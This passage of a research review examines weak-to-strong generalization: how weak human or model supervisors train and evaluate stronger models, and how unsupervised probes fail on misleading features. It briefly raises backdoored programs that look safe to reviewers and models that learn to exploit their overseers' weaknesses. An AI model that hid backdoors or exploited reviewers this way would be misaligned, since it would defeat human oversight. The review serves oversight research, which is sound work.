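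The network can outperform the players it learns from through a kind of majority vote. A network that copies players perfectly makes each move, including mistakes, as often as they do. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a network cannot outperform the best of those players. The improvement appears when the network almost always plays the move it assigns the highest probability. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest split among six mistakes, none chosen by more than 15%. The most common move is the best one, even though 60% of players miss it.

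This works only if players make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall for the same trap, the most common move will be the wrong one. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of diversity in the games.

These networks had no earlier training, so the games could not have elicited an existing ability. All of the improvement came from errors cancelling out. The same effect would occur in a weak-to-strong experiment with human supervisors, and it might fully account for a high PGR. Researchers should therefore have several people label each example and compare the student with the labelers' majority vote as well as with the average individual labeler.

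Bowman and colleagues' figures suggest how much this could matter. Voting raised unaided accuracy by about nine percentage points on exam questions, perhaps because the participants knew different subjects, but by only 1.4 points on the timed reading. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the contrast is only weak evidence. But the worry in oversight is that all the reviewers will miss the same flaw because none of them could have found it.

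Methods that try to estimate how reliable a weak label is have a similar limitation. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) describes one that asks the supervisor the same question several times and gives less weight to uncertain labels. This detects inconsistent answers, but a person with a firm misconception gives the same wrong answer every time and so looks reliable. The paper lists annotators' biases and expertise among the problems that need further research.

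### How much evidence is there from human supervisors?

Experiments that train a strong model on real human errors and score it against trustworthy answers are still rare compared with those that use small models as supervisors. Two examples are the studies by Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt and by Wen and colleagues. On tasks where the model was far better than people, such as the one about who wrote a blog post, Wen and colleagues' label-free method brought out the model's ability significantly better than training on human labels did. The human labels were evidently a poor guide to that ability. The imitation argument would predict this, but so would the labels' accuracy of only about 60%, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Wen and colleagues would have needed a third student, trained on correct labels with the same share flipped at random.

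The same group also trained a complete assistant without human labels. On average, it matched an assistant trained on the human labels that a company would use in production, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. So the value of human labels depends on the kind of task.

Burns and colleagues suggested using third-grade children as weak supervisors. Children that age lack the ability to do many tasks, however much time they have, and adults can supply the right answers. Training a student model on the children's labels would show whether it copies mistakes that come from a human way of thinking. Pretraining leakage would remain, so the results could still overestimate how well adults would supervise a superhuman model.

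Simulating human mistakes would be cheaper. Researchers could collect a few hundred real judgements, train a language model to predict them, and have it label thousands more examples. But this model would reproduce only the mistakes that a language model can predict. The strong model would therefore find them easier to imitate than real people's mistakes, and the results would probably be too pessimistic. Comparing the simulated supervisor with a small model that makes random errors would at least give a range of results.

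### Mathematics as a test with real people

Until recently, experiments with adult supervisors had to handicap them or choose people who knew little about the subject. Models now surpass experts in parts of mathematics, so even well-trained people can be weak supervisors there without a handicap. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, can supply the ground truth that people cannot. None of the studies above uses this setup, so the following design is a proposal.

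The supervisors could be mathematics graduates. Each would read a mathematical claim with a plausible argument for it, take as long as they liked, and decide whether the claim was true. The researchers would have a machine-checked proof of every true claim and a machine-checked disproof of every false one. They need the disproofs because a checker's failure to accept an argument doesn't show that the claim is false. The arguments for true and false claims should also come from the same model and be of similar length, or the student could learn to tell them apart by style.

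The claims would have to be new to the student. Someone would also have to confirm that each formal statement means the same as the English version the graduates read, because the checker verifies only the formal statement.

The most informative part would be the comparison between supervisors. Researchers could train copies of the same student on four sets of labels with equal accuracy:

- the graduates' own verdicts;
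- the verdicts of a small model;
- correct labels with random errors;
- correct labels with errors on the longest arguments.

They would repeat this with students of several sizes and measure both PGR and the share of mistakes that each student repeats, using the strong ceiling's share as the baseline. If larger students copy fewer of the small model's mistakes but more of the graduates', then imitation saliency is a real problem, and results with small supervisors are too optimistic. If larger students copy fewer of both, small models are better stand-ins than their critics fear.

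The cost would be manageable. If three people each spent ten minutes on every one of 2,000 claims, the work would take 1,000 hours. At $20 an hour, the minimum that Bowman and colleagues' participants received, that would cost $20,000. Mathematics graduates would probably cost several times as much. With three verdicts on each claim, the researchers could also separate individual slips from shared misconceptions by training one student on single verdicts and another on the majority verdict.

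The graduates would be judging mathematics that is hard to follow, but its false claims would not be designed to deceive them. This is an important difference from other oversight problems, where a model trained to win people's approval may learn to write arguments that exploit their weaknesses.

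## How should the weak and strong models be paired?

The mathematics study proposed above would use students of several sizes, because a result from one pair of models may not hold for another. Papers usually describe the gap between supervisor and student in parameters or training compute, which are easy to look up. But an experiment depends on how much better the student could do the task than the supervisor.

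### A gap in compute is not a gap in ability

EleutherAI uses the rough rule that training compute grows with the square of a model's size if developers increase the training text in proportion to the number of parameters. A model 16 times as large therefore takes about 256 times as much compute to train. On an easy task, the larger model may still perform no better.

The two models can also come from different families, which differ in design and training text. One may be a base model and the other an assistant, or a model trained at length on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

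In one experiment, the supervisors were more accurate on average than the students when training began. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, on 15 of the 2023 language tasks. The fine-tuned supervisors averaged 79.2%, and the students averaged 75.1% before any fine-tuning. The students counted as strong because they reached 86.3% when trained on ground truth.

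Sometimes even the ceiling is lower than the supervisor's score. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, used Qwen2.5 models that had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. On 40 competition problems, the supervisor, with 7 billion parameters, scored 65%, and the ceiling model, with 14 billion, scored 60%. The difference is only two problems, but it made the gap negative, so a student that scored 57.5%, below both models, was credited with recovering 150% of the gap.

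Researchers should therefore define the gap by the supervisor's score and the strong ceiling, and report the student's score before training beside them.

### The same method at different gaps

The auxiliary confidence loss, the 2023 method that rewards a student for being confident in its own answer, shows how much the gap can matter. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For a yes/no question, let *w* be the supervisor's probability of "yes", *s* the student's, and *ŝ* the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. Burns and colleagues use

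loss = (1 − α) × CE(*s*, *w*) + α × CE(*s*, *ŝ*),

where CE, the cross-entropy, is smallest when *s* equals the second number in the brackets. This is the same as training the student on a single blended target, (1 − α)*w* + α*ŝ*.

Suppose the student assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor assigns it 0.3. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training makes the student slightly more confident in "yes", even though the supervisor's answer is "no". With α = 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but still answers "yes".

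Two details keep the student from just becoming more confident in its first guesses. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student can first learn the task from the labels. The cutoff for rounding also moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", because otherwise the student could become confident by giving every question the same answer.

The confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. A likely reason is that the loss reinforces the student's own predictions, and a small student is more often wrong when it disagrees with its supervisor. But Burns and colleagues also let α, the weight on those predictions, rise to 0.75 for the largest students and only 0.5 for the others, so some of the difference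 may come from the higher α.

EleutherAI tried the same loss on a much narrower gap, with the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The team discarded four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21, which is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21, but the advantage wasn't significant in either of the team's two statistical tests (*p* = 0.135 and 0.079). Both tests account for the size of the differences, so plain training probably won on the other five datasets by more than the confidence loss typically won on the 16.

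This result is consistent with the original one. EleutherAI estimates that its pair falls in a part of the 2023 chart where the loss also had little effect, though the estimate assumes that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters. By the rule above, the pair spans about 2.4 orders of magnitude in compute, while the widest pair in 2023 spanned seven. The alignment plan that Burns and colleagues describe needs to bridge at most four, so the most impressive result comes from a wider gap than the plan requires, and the inconclusive one from a narrower gap. A test at four orders of magnitude, with the same α for every student, would be more useful than either.

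Bootstrapping replaces one wide gap between supervisor and student with several narrow ones by passing labels up through models of intermediate size. In 2023, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. On chess puzzles, the accuracy of students trained directly on the first supervisor's labels levelled off as the gap grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising.

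Bootstrapping did little for the other tasks, which makes sense because chess was the only task where students recovered much more of a narrow gap than of a wide one. Each step also used 50,000 new puzzles, so the full chain had three times as many weakly labelled puzzles as plain training. A fair comparison would give plain training the same total. Bootstrapping matters more to the alignment plan than these results suggest, since people hope to align a slightly superhuman model and have it help align the next. Nobody could then check the labels after the first step.

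### Predicting the gain from disagreement

A researcher who has several possible supervisors would like to know which will produce the best student, preferably without an answer key. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result that seems to offer this:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Error here is the average squared distance from the true answers, and misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so if the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

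The proof is geometric and treats each model's answers to every possible question as one point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, along with every point on the straight line between it and the student, then a small step along that line can't bring the student closer to the supervisor, because the student is already as close as it can get. The angle at the student, between the supervisor and the truth, must therefore be at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

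That argument relies on several assumptions:

- The answers are numbers, scored by squared error.
- The student's reachable points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- The student is able to represent the truth.
- The student fits the weak labels as well as it possibly can, with unlimited data.

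Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms, which shrink as the student gets closer to being able to represent the truth and as the number of labels grows. In their experiments with simulated data and the chemical properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit.

One proposed rule is to train a student on each supervisor's labels and keep the student with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. With eight supervisors, this rule picked the best student on two molecular datasets and the fourth best on a third. Some of the values were negative on two of the datasets, which is impossible for a squared error, so the neglected terms were not small.

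Researchers can measure misfit without ground truth, but ranking students by misfit alone could favour a terrible supervisor, whose student improves a great deal and is still poor. A modest set of trusted answers would be enough to estimate each supervisor's error. It would also help with a worse problem, which is that misfit can measure the student's gain only if researchers already know which model is stronger at the task. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss instead. The same thing happened when they kept the larger network as the student but gave both networks much less pretraining data, because the larger one then learned worse features than the smaller.

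The theorem doesn't cover yes/no tasks, where simple counting shows what can go wrong:

gain = mistakes corrected − new mistakes

disagreement = mistakes corrected + new mistakes

A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of questions could be 20 points better, 20 points worse or anything in between.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues looked for a predictor that researchers can measure before training the student. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

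similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice. Researchers can measure agreement without ground truth, but they need some correct answers to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

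Across the 12 pairs and 15 tasks, students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors (*r* = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between the models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for that gap, the correlation fell to −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity is therefore worth reporting, but it is a weak guide to choosing a pair. The correlation also doesn't show that lower similarity causes larger gains, since nobody has yet made a supervisor less similar to its student while keeping everything else about the supervisor the same.

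A possible explanation is that the supervisor knows things the student does not. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, as expected from elicitation. On questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some are probably luck, because two copies of one model trained on different data can give different answers to close yes/no questions. Training a second ceiling model on another sample of correct labels would show how many were luck.

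If the supervisor passes on knowledge, the usual ceiling is too low. Counting every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right raises the ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2%. The students averaged 82.5%, so they recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisor and the usual ceiling, or 33% if the higher ceiling is used.

The same paper compared 130 language models and found that more accurate ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If this trend continues, a pair of recent models may produce smaller gains than a pair of older models with an equally large gap in capability.

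The implications for human supervisors are less clear. People may make quite different mistakes from a language model, which by this account should help the student. But a student can have different weaknesses from people and still predict what they would say. Similarity measures whether two parties make the same mistakes, while imitation saliency concerns whether one can represent the other's mistakes. An experiment could separate the two by training the student to predict each of two equally accurate supervisors, one from its own model family and one from another, and measuring how well it predicts each.

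### Students that have already learned to reason

The students in the 2023 experiments were base models. Today's leading models have had extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, and recent work on reasoning suggests that this training can reverse the effect of a weak supervisor.

Yuan and colleagues gave their students complete worked solutions instead of yes/no labels. In one pairing, the supervisor had 1.5 billion parameters and had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, while the student had seven billion parameters and no such training. The student's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 60.2% to 71.2%, although the supervisor scored only 59.0%. The same student scored 80.2% after its own reinforcement learning, which served as the ceiling, so it recovered about 58% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The paper's headline figure of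 94% comes from keeping only the solutions with correct final answers, which requires an answer key.

A far larger supervisor, with 32 billion parameters but no reinforcement learning, was a worse teacher, and its student scored 67.2%. It had been more accurate than the smaller supervisor on the 40 competition problems (42.5% versus 27.5%), so neither size nor accuracy identified the better teacher here.

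The students seem to have learned mainly how to write out a long solution. When Yuan and colleagues trained a student only on the small supervisor's solutions with wrong answers, it still averaged 43.8% across five tests, compared with 45.6% when trained on all the solutions and 30.7% before training. A student that can already work through a problem at length has less to gain from such a supervisor and may get worse.

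Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, tested students of this kind. One, with seven billion parameters, scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME. Training it to match a supervisor that scored 51.3% pulled it down to about 50%. They then tried passing on only what reinforcement learning had changed in the supervisor. For each possible next word, the student's reward was

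log(supervisor's probability after reinforcement learning / its probability before).

Suppose training lowered the probability the supervisor gives one step in a proof from 60% to 50%, and raised another step's from 10% to 30%. A student that copies the trained supervisor learns to prefer the first step. If the reward is instead the natural log of the new probability divided by the old, the first step scores −0.18 and the second 1.10, so the student moves towards the second. This method raised the student from 56.7% to 63.1%.

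*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which the student started out much weaker than its supervisor. Both methods trained the student on mathematics, and the test used difficult science questions.

| Experiment | Student before | Supervisor | After copying the supervisor | After learning only the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: mathematics, student not yet trained to reason | 60.2% | 59.0% | 71.2% | Not tested |
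| *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*: science questions | 38.9% | 51.8% | 54.4% | 56.5% |
| Feng and colleagues: AIME 2024, student already trained to reason | 56.7% | 51.3% | About 50% | 63.1% |

The students in the first and third rows both started above their supervisors, but copying those supervisors helped one student and harmed the other. The tests and models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the students' earlier training is the obvious explanation for the difference. PGR would partly hide this harm, as it did on chess.

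*Allspark* (2026) notes that recent methods often transfer a change in the weak model instead of its whole behaviour. This is a sensible way to save computing time, which is the main aim of Feng and colleagues, but it is harder to apply to human oversight. The supervisor's improvement came from rewards for verifiably correct answers, and there is no earlier copy of a person to use for comparison.

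A student model's earlier training also affects how well it learns from wrong rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for matching an answer key in which some answers had been replaced with the model's own most common mistake. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models got worse results once half were wrong. Some of Qwen's advantage may come from test problems leaking into its training data, since one of its mathematics models can complete many of them from memory.

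But a model's family alone doesn't determine whether it improves when some of the training answers are wrong. Rahman and colleagues further trained a three-billion-parameter Llama base model on mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. With the extra mathematical training, the model improved even when 70% of the answers were wrong. The ordinary assistant version, which has the same size and design, did not improve at all.

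Small base models are still useful for studying how a student learns from flawed labels, because researchers can change the model's size and keep most other things fixed. They are a poor guide to how the same labels would affect a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning. The most direct check would be to give the same weak labels to one open model at three stages (base, fine-tuned on worked solutions, and trained by reinforcement learning). Each version needs its own ceiling and a score from before it is trained on the weak labels.

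### What a series of pairs can show

A single pair of models can't show how results change as the gap between weak and strong grows. In the 2023 experiments, PGR rose with student size on language questions and fell on chess, but a team that tested only one narrow-gap pair might have concluded that the two tasks were about equally promising. For overseeing much stronger models, the direction of the trend matters more than the score for any one pair.

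The ranking of methods can also change with the size of the student. A team would have dropped the confidence loss if it had tested only small students, and recommended it to everyone if it had tested only the largest. The methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found in 2026 may also rank differently on other pairs, since they were found with a single main pair.

Changing both models at once makes a trend hard to interpret, so it is better to use a grid that pairs every supervisor with every student. Three supervisors and four students would give 12 combinations. The grid shows what a more capable student does with the same supervisor's mistakes, and how much the same student gains from better labels. For one method, it needs only 19 training runs: three for the supervisors, four for the ceilings and 12 for the students. A second method adds 12 more, because it can reuse the supervisors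 and ceilings.

Researchers should predict the largest student's accuracy from the other students' results before testing it. If the prediction is wrong, they have little reason to extend the trend to models beyond the grid. Even a correct prediction doesn't tell them how people compare with the model supervisors. Collecting a few hundred human labels on the same questions would help to show where people rank, at least by accuracy.

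## What should the training examples look like?

Suppose a few hundred human labels show that people answer 75% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. A supervisor with that accuracy might consider every question and get a quarter of them wrong without knowing which, or might get the easier half right and guess on the rest. In the second case, if the supervisor leaves the hard half blank instead of guessing, researchers receive half as many labels, but all of them are correct.

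Most weak-to-strong experiments simulate a supervisor who labels every example. Easy-to-hard generalization experiments simulate one who labels only the easy examples, so the student trains on correct labels for those and is tested on hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried both in 2023 and thought it unclear which was closer to the real problem.

### Wrong labels and missing examples

| | Supervisor labels everything | Supervisor labels only easy cases |
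|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The same mix as in the test | Easier than in the test |
| Training labels | Some wrong | All correct |
| Plain training with unlimited data | The student learns the supervisor's mistakes | The student masters easy cases, but nothing settles its answers on hard ones |
| Similar oversight task | Approving or rejecting every change to a program | Mathematics, with many solved problems and some open ones |

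P(*x*) is how often an example *x* appears, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer to it. When a supervisor labels every example, its mistakes distort P(*y* | *x*) but leave P(*x*) unchanged. Labeling only the easy examples distorts P(*x*) instead, which statisticians call covariate shift. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct either distortion.

This difference affects whether the student learns to imitate the supervisor. In the earlier calculation, a label favoured "answer as the supervisor would" over "answer correctly" only when the supervisor was wrong. Correct labels on easy cases don't favour either rule, because both give the same answers there. On hard cases, the student will therefore follow whichever rule was more probable before training.

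In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) prefer the easy-to-hard analogy because people can supervise easy tasks reliably. This assumes that people know which tasks are easy. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5–20% of weak labels in which a small supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were. Their supervisors' confidence was also a fairly good guide to accuracy, whereas Bowman and colleagues' participants became overconfident when a model helped them. A well-hidden backdoor is a worse problem because it makes a dangerous program look like an easy, safe one, so the reviewer would see no reason to leave it unlabeled.

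### Training on easy cases only

Chess puzzles have a difficulty rating, which rises when players fail to solve them. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

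Language tasks have no such rating, so the researchers trained models of several sizes on correct labels and measured each question's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that, along with all larger ones, answered it correctly. They then trained students on questions up to a given difficulty, always with correct labels and the same number of examples. Even with correct labels, students limited to easier questions generally scored lower on the full test. Large students often did well on easy data anyway, but small students got worse when the training questions became too hard for them to fit.

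Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were more optimistic. They measured the supervision gap recovered (SGR), using accuracy on hard questions throughout:

SGR = (trained on easy data − no training data) / (trained on hard data − no training data)

Unlike PGR, SGR already subtracts what the strong model can do without labels. With up to ten solved examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B usually recovered 70–100% of the gap on science, trivia and mathematics questions. Easy data could be the better choice when hard data was harder to label, for instance when 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. The benefit shrank as the test questions became harder relative to the examples. On college science and mathematics, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

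The labels may have contributed little to these figures. Shrivastava and colleagues recovered more than half of a comparable gap using randomly labelled examples. Hase and colleagues argue that their examples did more than show the model the format, because the difficulty of the examples affected the results. Repeating the experiment with random labels on the same easy questions would be a stricter check. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

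Sun and colleagues studied a harder task, competition mathematics, and separated writing a solution from judging one. They trained reward models on problems from the easiest three of five difficulty levels, then used these models to weight votes among many solutions to each test problem. Their best system scored 52.5% with 1,024 solutions per problem. An unweighted majority vote among 256 solutions from models of the same size, also trained on easy problems, scored 43–46%. The weighting helped most on the hard problems, which suggests that judgement carries over from easy to hard problems better than problem-solving does. This is encouraging for weak-to-strong experiments, most of which train the student to judge.

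Reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward model was less successful than the headline result suggests. A seven-billion-parameter model reached 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model trained on all levels. But it improved mostly on easy problems, from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it went from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of roughly 260.

### How far does the improvement reach?

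Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute both of these optimistic results. They took the published answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and estimated an ability θ for every model and a difficulty β for every question, using

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

One study sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, using a scale on which a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. The model improved mostly on groups close in difficulty to the one it was trained on. On much easier or harder groups, it sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning.

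Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. If training on easy questions and training on hard questions each raise accuracy by one point, SGR is 100%, while Kordi and colleagues would record a gain of one point. They also started with instruction-tuned models, which leave less to elicit than base models do. On their smallest benchmark, each group had only about 76 training questions.

The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes Qwen models trained on 802 simpler planning tasks. Every method tested improved results on harder tasks except plain fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used, and reinforcement learning did best.

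Even reinforcement learning seems to generalize only to a limited extent from easy problems to hard ones. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), training on easy physics problems raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on medium problems from 26.7% to 43.2%, but on hard ones only from 0.3% to 1.2%. *POPE* (2026) reports that adding easy problems to a set of hard ones sped up early progress on the hard ones but led to a worse final result than training on the hard ones alone. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for a synthetic task. A model learned to solve problems more complex than any it had trained on, provided that its training included simple ones, though very simple problems alone were not enough.

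These experiments rewarded models for solving problems. A model has to find a correct solution before reinforcement learning can reward it, and on very hard problems it may never find one. A student that only says whether a program is safe doesn't face this obstacle, so its improvement could extend further beyond the training difficulty. Researchers should still report its accuracy at several distances from that difficulty, because in the chess experiment the average over all puzzles hid the failure on the hardest ones.

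### Hard for whom?

Easy-to-hard experiments need a measure of difficulty. Hase and colleagues used seven, including school grade, experts' ratings, question length and number of reasoning steps. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another.

Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty often poorly predict what is hard for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on school mathematics problems but at −0.08 on competition problems. In a set of advanced exam questions, those with longer answers were slightly easier for models. Among the easy physics problems, those on postgraduate topics were the easiest for the model, apparently because "easy" problems generated on advanced topics tend to require only trivial reasoning.

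Asking a model to rate difficulty does not avoid the problem. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the easier question from each pair. Its rankings agreed well with human difficulty levels on competition mathematics but poorly on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context could make them easier for small models.

For oversight, the training set should contain cases that people can label correctly, so it should be chosen by how hard the questions are for people. But a test set chosen the same way may be full of questions that people find hard and the student finds easy. A high score would then show that the student kept an ability it already had. A better test uses questions that people find hard and the untrained student tends to miss, but that the strong ceiling gets right. Researchers can find these by recording how accurately people and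 the untrained student answer each test question. They can then report results separately for each combination.

### What benchmarks leave out

Difficulty is only one way in which training examples can be unrepresentative. Canavan and colleagues identify three properties of real data that benchmarks usually lack:

- **Salient features other than truth.** The model may represent who believes a statement more strongly than whether it is true.
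- **Lopsided classes.** Nearly all the programs that a reviewer sees may be harmless.
- **Questions without a definite answer.** The model may know too little to answer, or the question may be a matter of values.

The concern about salient features began with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method for finding what a model believes without using labels. It takes a statement and its negation and looks for a pattern in the model's internal features that gives them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the lowest possible

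penalty = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The penalty is zero when one statement gets probability 1 and the other gets 0. Truth fits this pattern because exactly one of the two statements is true, but so does "a professor agrees with this" if the professor agrees with exactly one of them. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's conditions. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent.

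Canavan and colleagues extended this test to more methods and more realistic data. Some methods put examples in the prompt, labeled either at random or with the model's own earlier predictions. Others used probes, linear classifiers trained on the model's internal features. Some probes were trained with CCS, some with a similar statistical method called PCA, and some with correct labels on the easy task of judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. The models were Llama 3.1 base models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

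| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salient feature | Choose the correct one of two mathematics solutions, after reading that a professor favours one of them at random | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods |
| Salient feature | Judge whether a political statement is factually correct | Nearly all methods followed the statement's political leaning more closely |
| Salient feature | Judge whether an online comment is sexually explicit | Nearly all methods followed its toxicity about as closely, or more so |
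| Lopsided classes | Tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after seeing 99% or 100% safe examples | Only one method scored above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| No definite answer | Judge mathematics solutions mixed with statements of political values | Methods were about as confident about the values as about the mathematics |

The size of the first effect depended on the feature. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because the model represents it more strongly. On the political statements, the same methods picked up political leaning when the prompt asked about it, as intended, but they also picked it up when the prompt asked about a different feature.

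In the test with computer commands, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. The exception was the probe trained on number comparisons, which scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Its training data contained no commands, so the shortage of malicious ones could not affect it. Even so, 0.87 may be too high. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have raised its score by recognizing which model wrote the steps.

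The CCS and PCA probes did at least as well as with balanced data when every mathematics solution in the training set was wrong, but much worse when every solution was correct. The researchers were surprised that training on only wrong solutions did no harm, and they did not explain why, so it would be risky to assume that imbalance will have a small or even predictable effect on a new task.

An ideal method would give extreme scores to mathematics solutions and middling scores to political values, which have no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A method that treats both alike gets 50%, and the ideal is close to 100%. Every method they tested got less than 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. Some methods had told the two data sources apart instead of judging the examples in either. Taking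 all the questions from one source would make this harder.

Two remedies only partly worked. One combined CCS with labels from the easy task, which were meant to rule out irrelevant features. The other pooled many probes in the hope that some would track the truth. Pooled PCA probes were the only ones that followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning.

The researchers also gave the unsupervised probes help that would not be available in practice. They used correct answers to decide whether a high score meant "true" or "false", and chose the layer of the network where CCS worked best on ordinary mathematics problems. Many of the methods still failed.

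### Do weak-to-strong methods have the same weaknesses?

Canavan and colleagues point out that some weak-to-strong methods reward confidence in much the same way as the methods they tested. They did not test weak-to-strong training or any other method that fine-tunes the model.

For example, Burns and colleagues' confidence method treats half of each batch as "yes", which suits their balanced datasets. If 1% of programs are malicious, nearly three quarters of batches of 32 will contain none, but the method would still push the student to call 16 programs in every batch malicious. The researchers got poor results from confidence methods on highly imbalanced data. They suggest estimating the right proportion from the weak labels, but the estimate would be far too low if the supervisor missed most malicious programs.

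Weak labels could also help, because they carry information about the task that an unsupervised method lacks. Suppose a supervisor judges whether political statements are accurate and is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to politics, its labels are evidence that the task is not to identify political leaning. But if it tends to believe statements from its own side, its labels will reinforce political leaning as the feature to learn.

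Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied weak-to-strong training on data with a misleading clue. In one of their image collections, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. About 5% of the training pictures break this pattern, and a classifier that relies on the background gets them wrong. The researchers varied the share of these exceptions in the supervisor's training data (*s*) and in the student's (*u*).

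Their theory covers linear models that predict a number. In the simplest case, where the student has plenty of data and represents the background quite differently from its supervisor,

student's gain over supervisor ∝ *g* + *M* × [(*t* − *s*)² − (*u* − *s*)²].

Here *t* is the share of unusual examples in the test, *g* is the number of dimensions in the supervisor's features that represent the background, and *M* measures how much usual and unusual examples differ in those features. If the student's data has the same mix as the supervisor's, *u* equals *s* and the gain is always positive. But if *s* is 0.4, *u* is 0.1 and *t* is 0.5, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so with *g* = 1 the student does worse than its supervisor whenever *M* is above 12.5. No amount of extra data from the same source would fix this.

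On all four image collections tested, giving the student more unusual pictures improved its results when the supervisor had learned from balanced data. If the supervisor had learned from the original lopsided data, more unusual pictures made the student worse, even on a balanced test. This is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for misleading clues. A likely reason is that a supervisor trained on lopsided data labels unusual pictures badly, so adding more of them adds more wrong labels.

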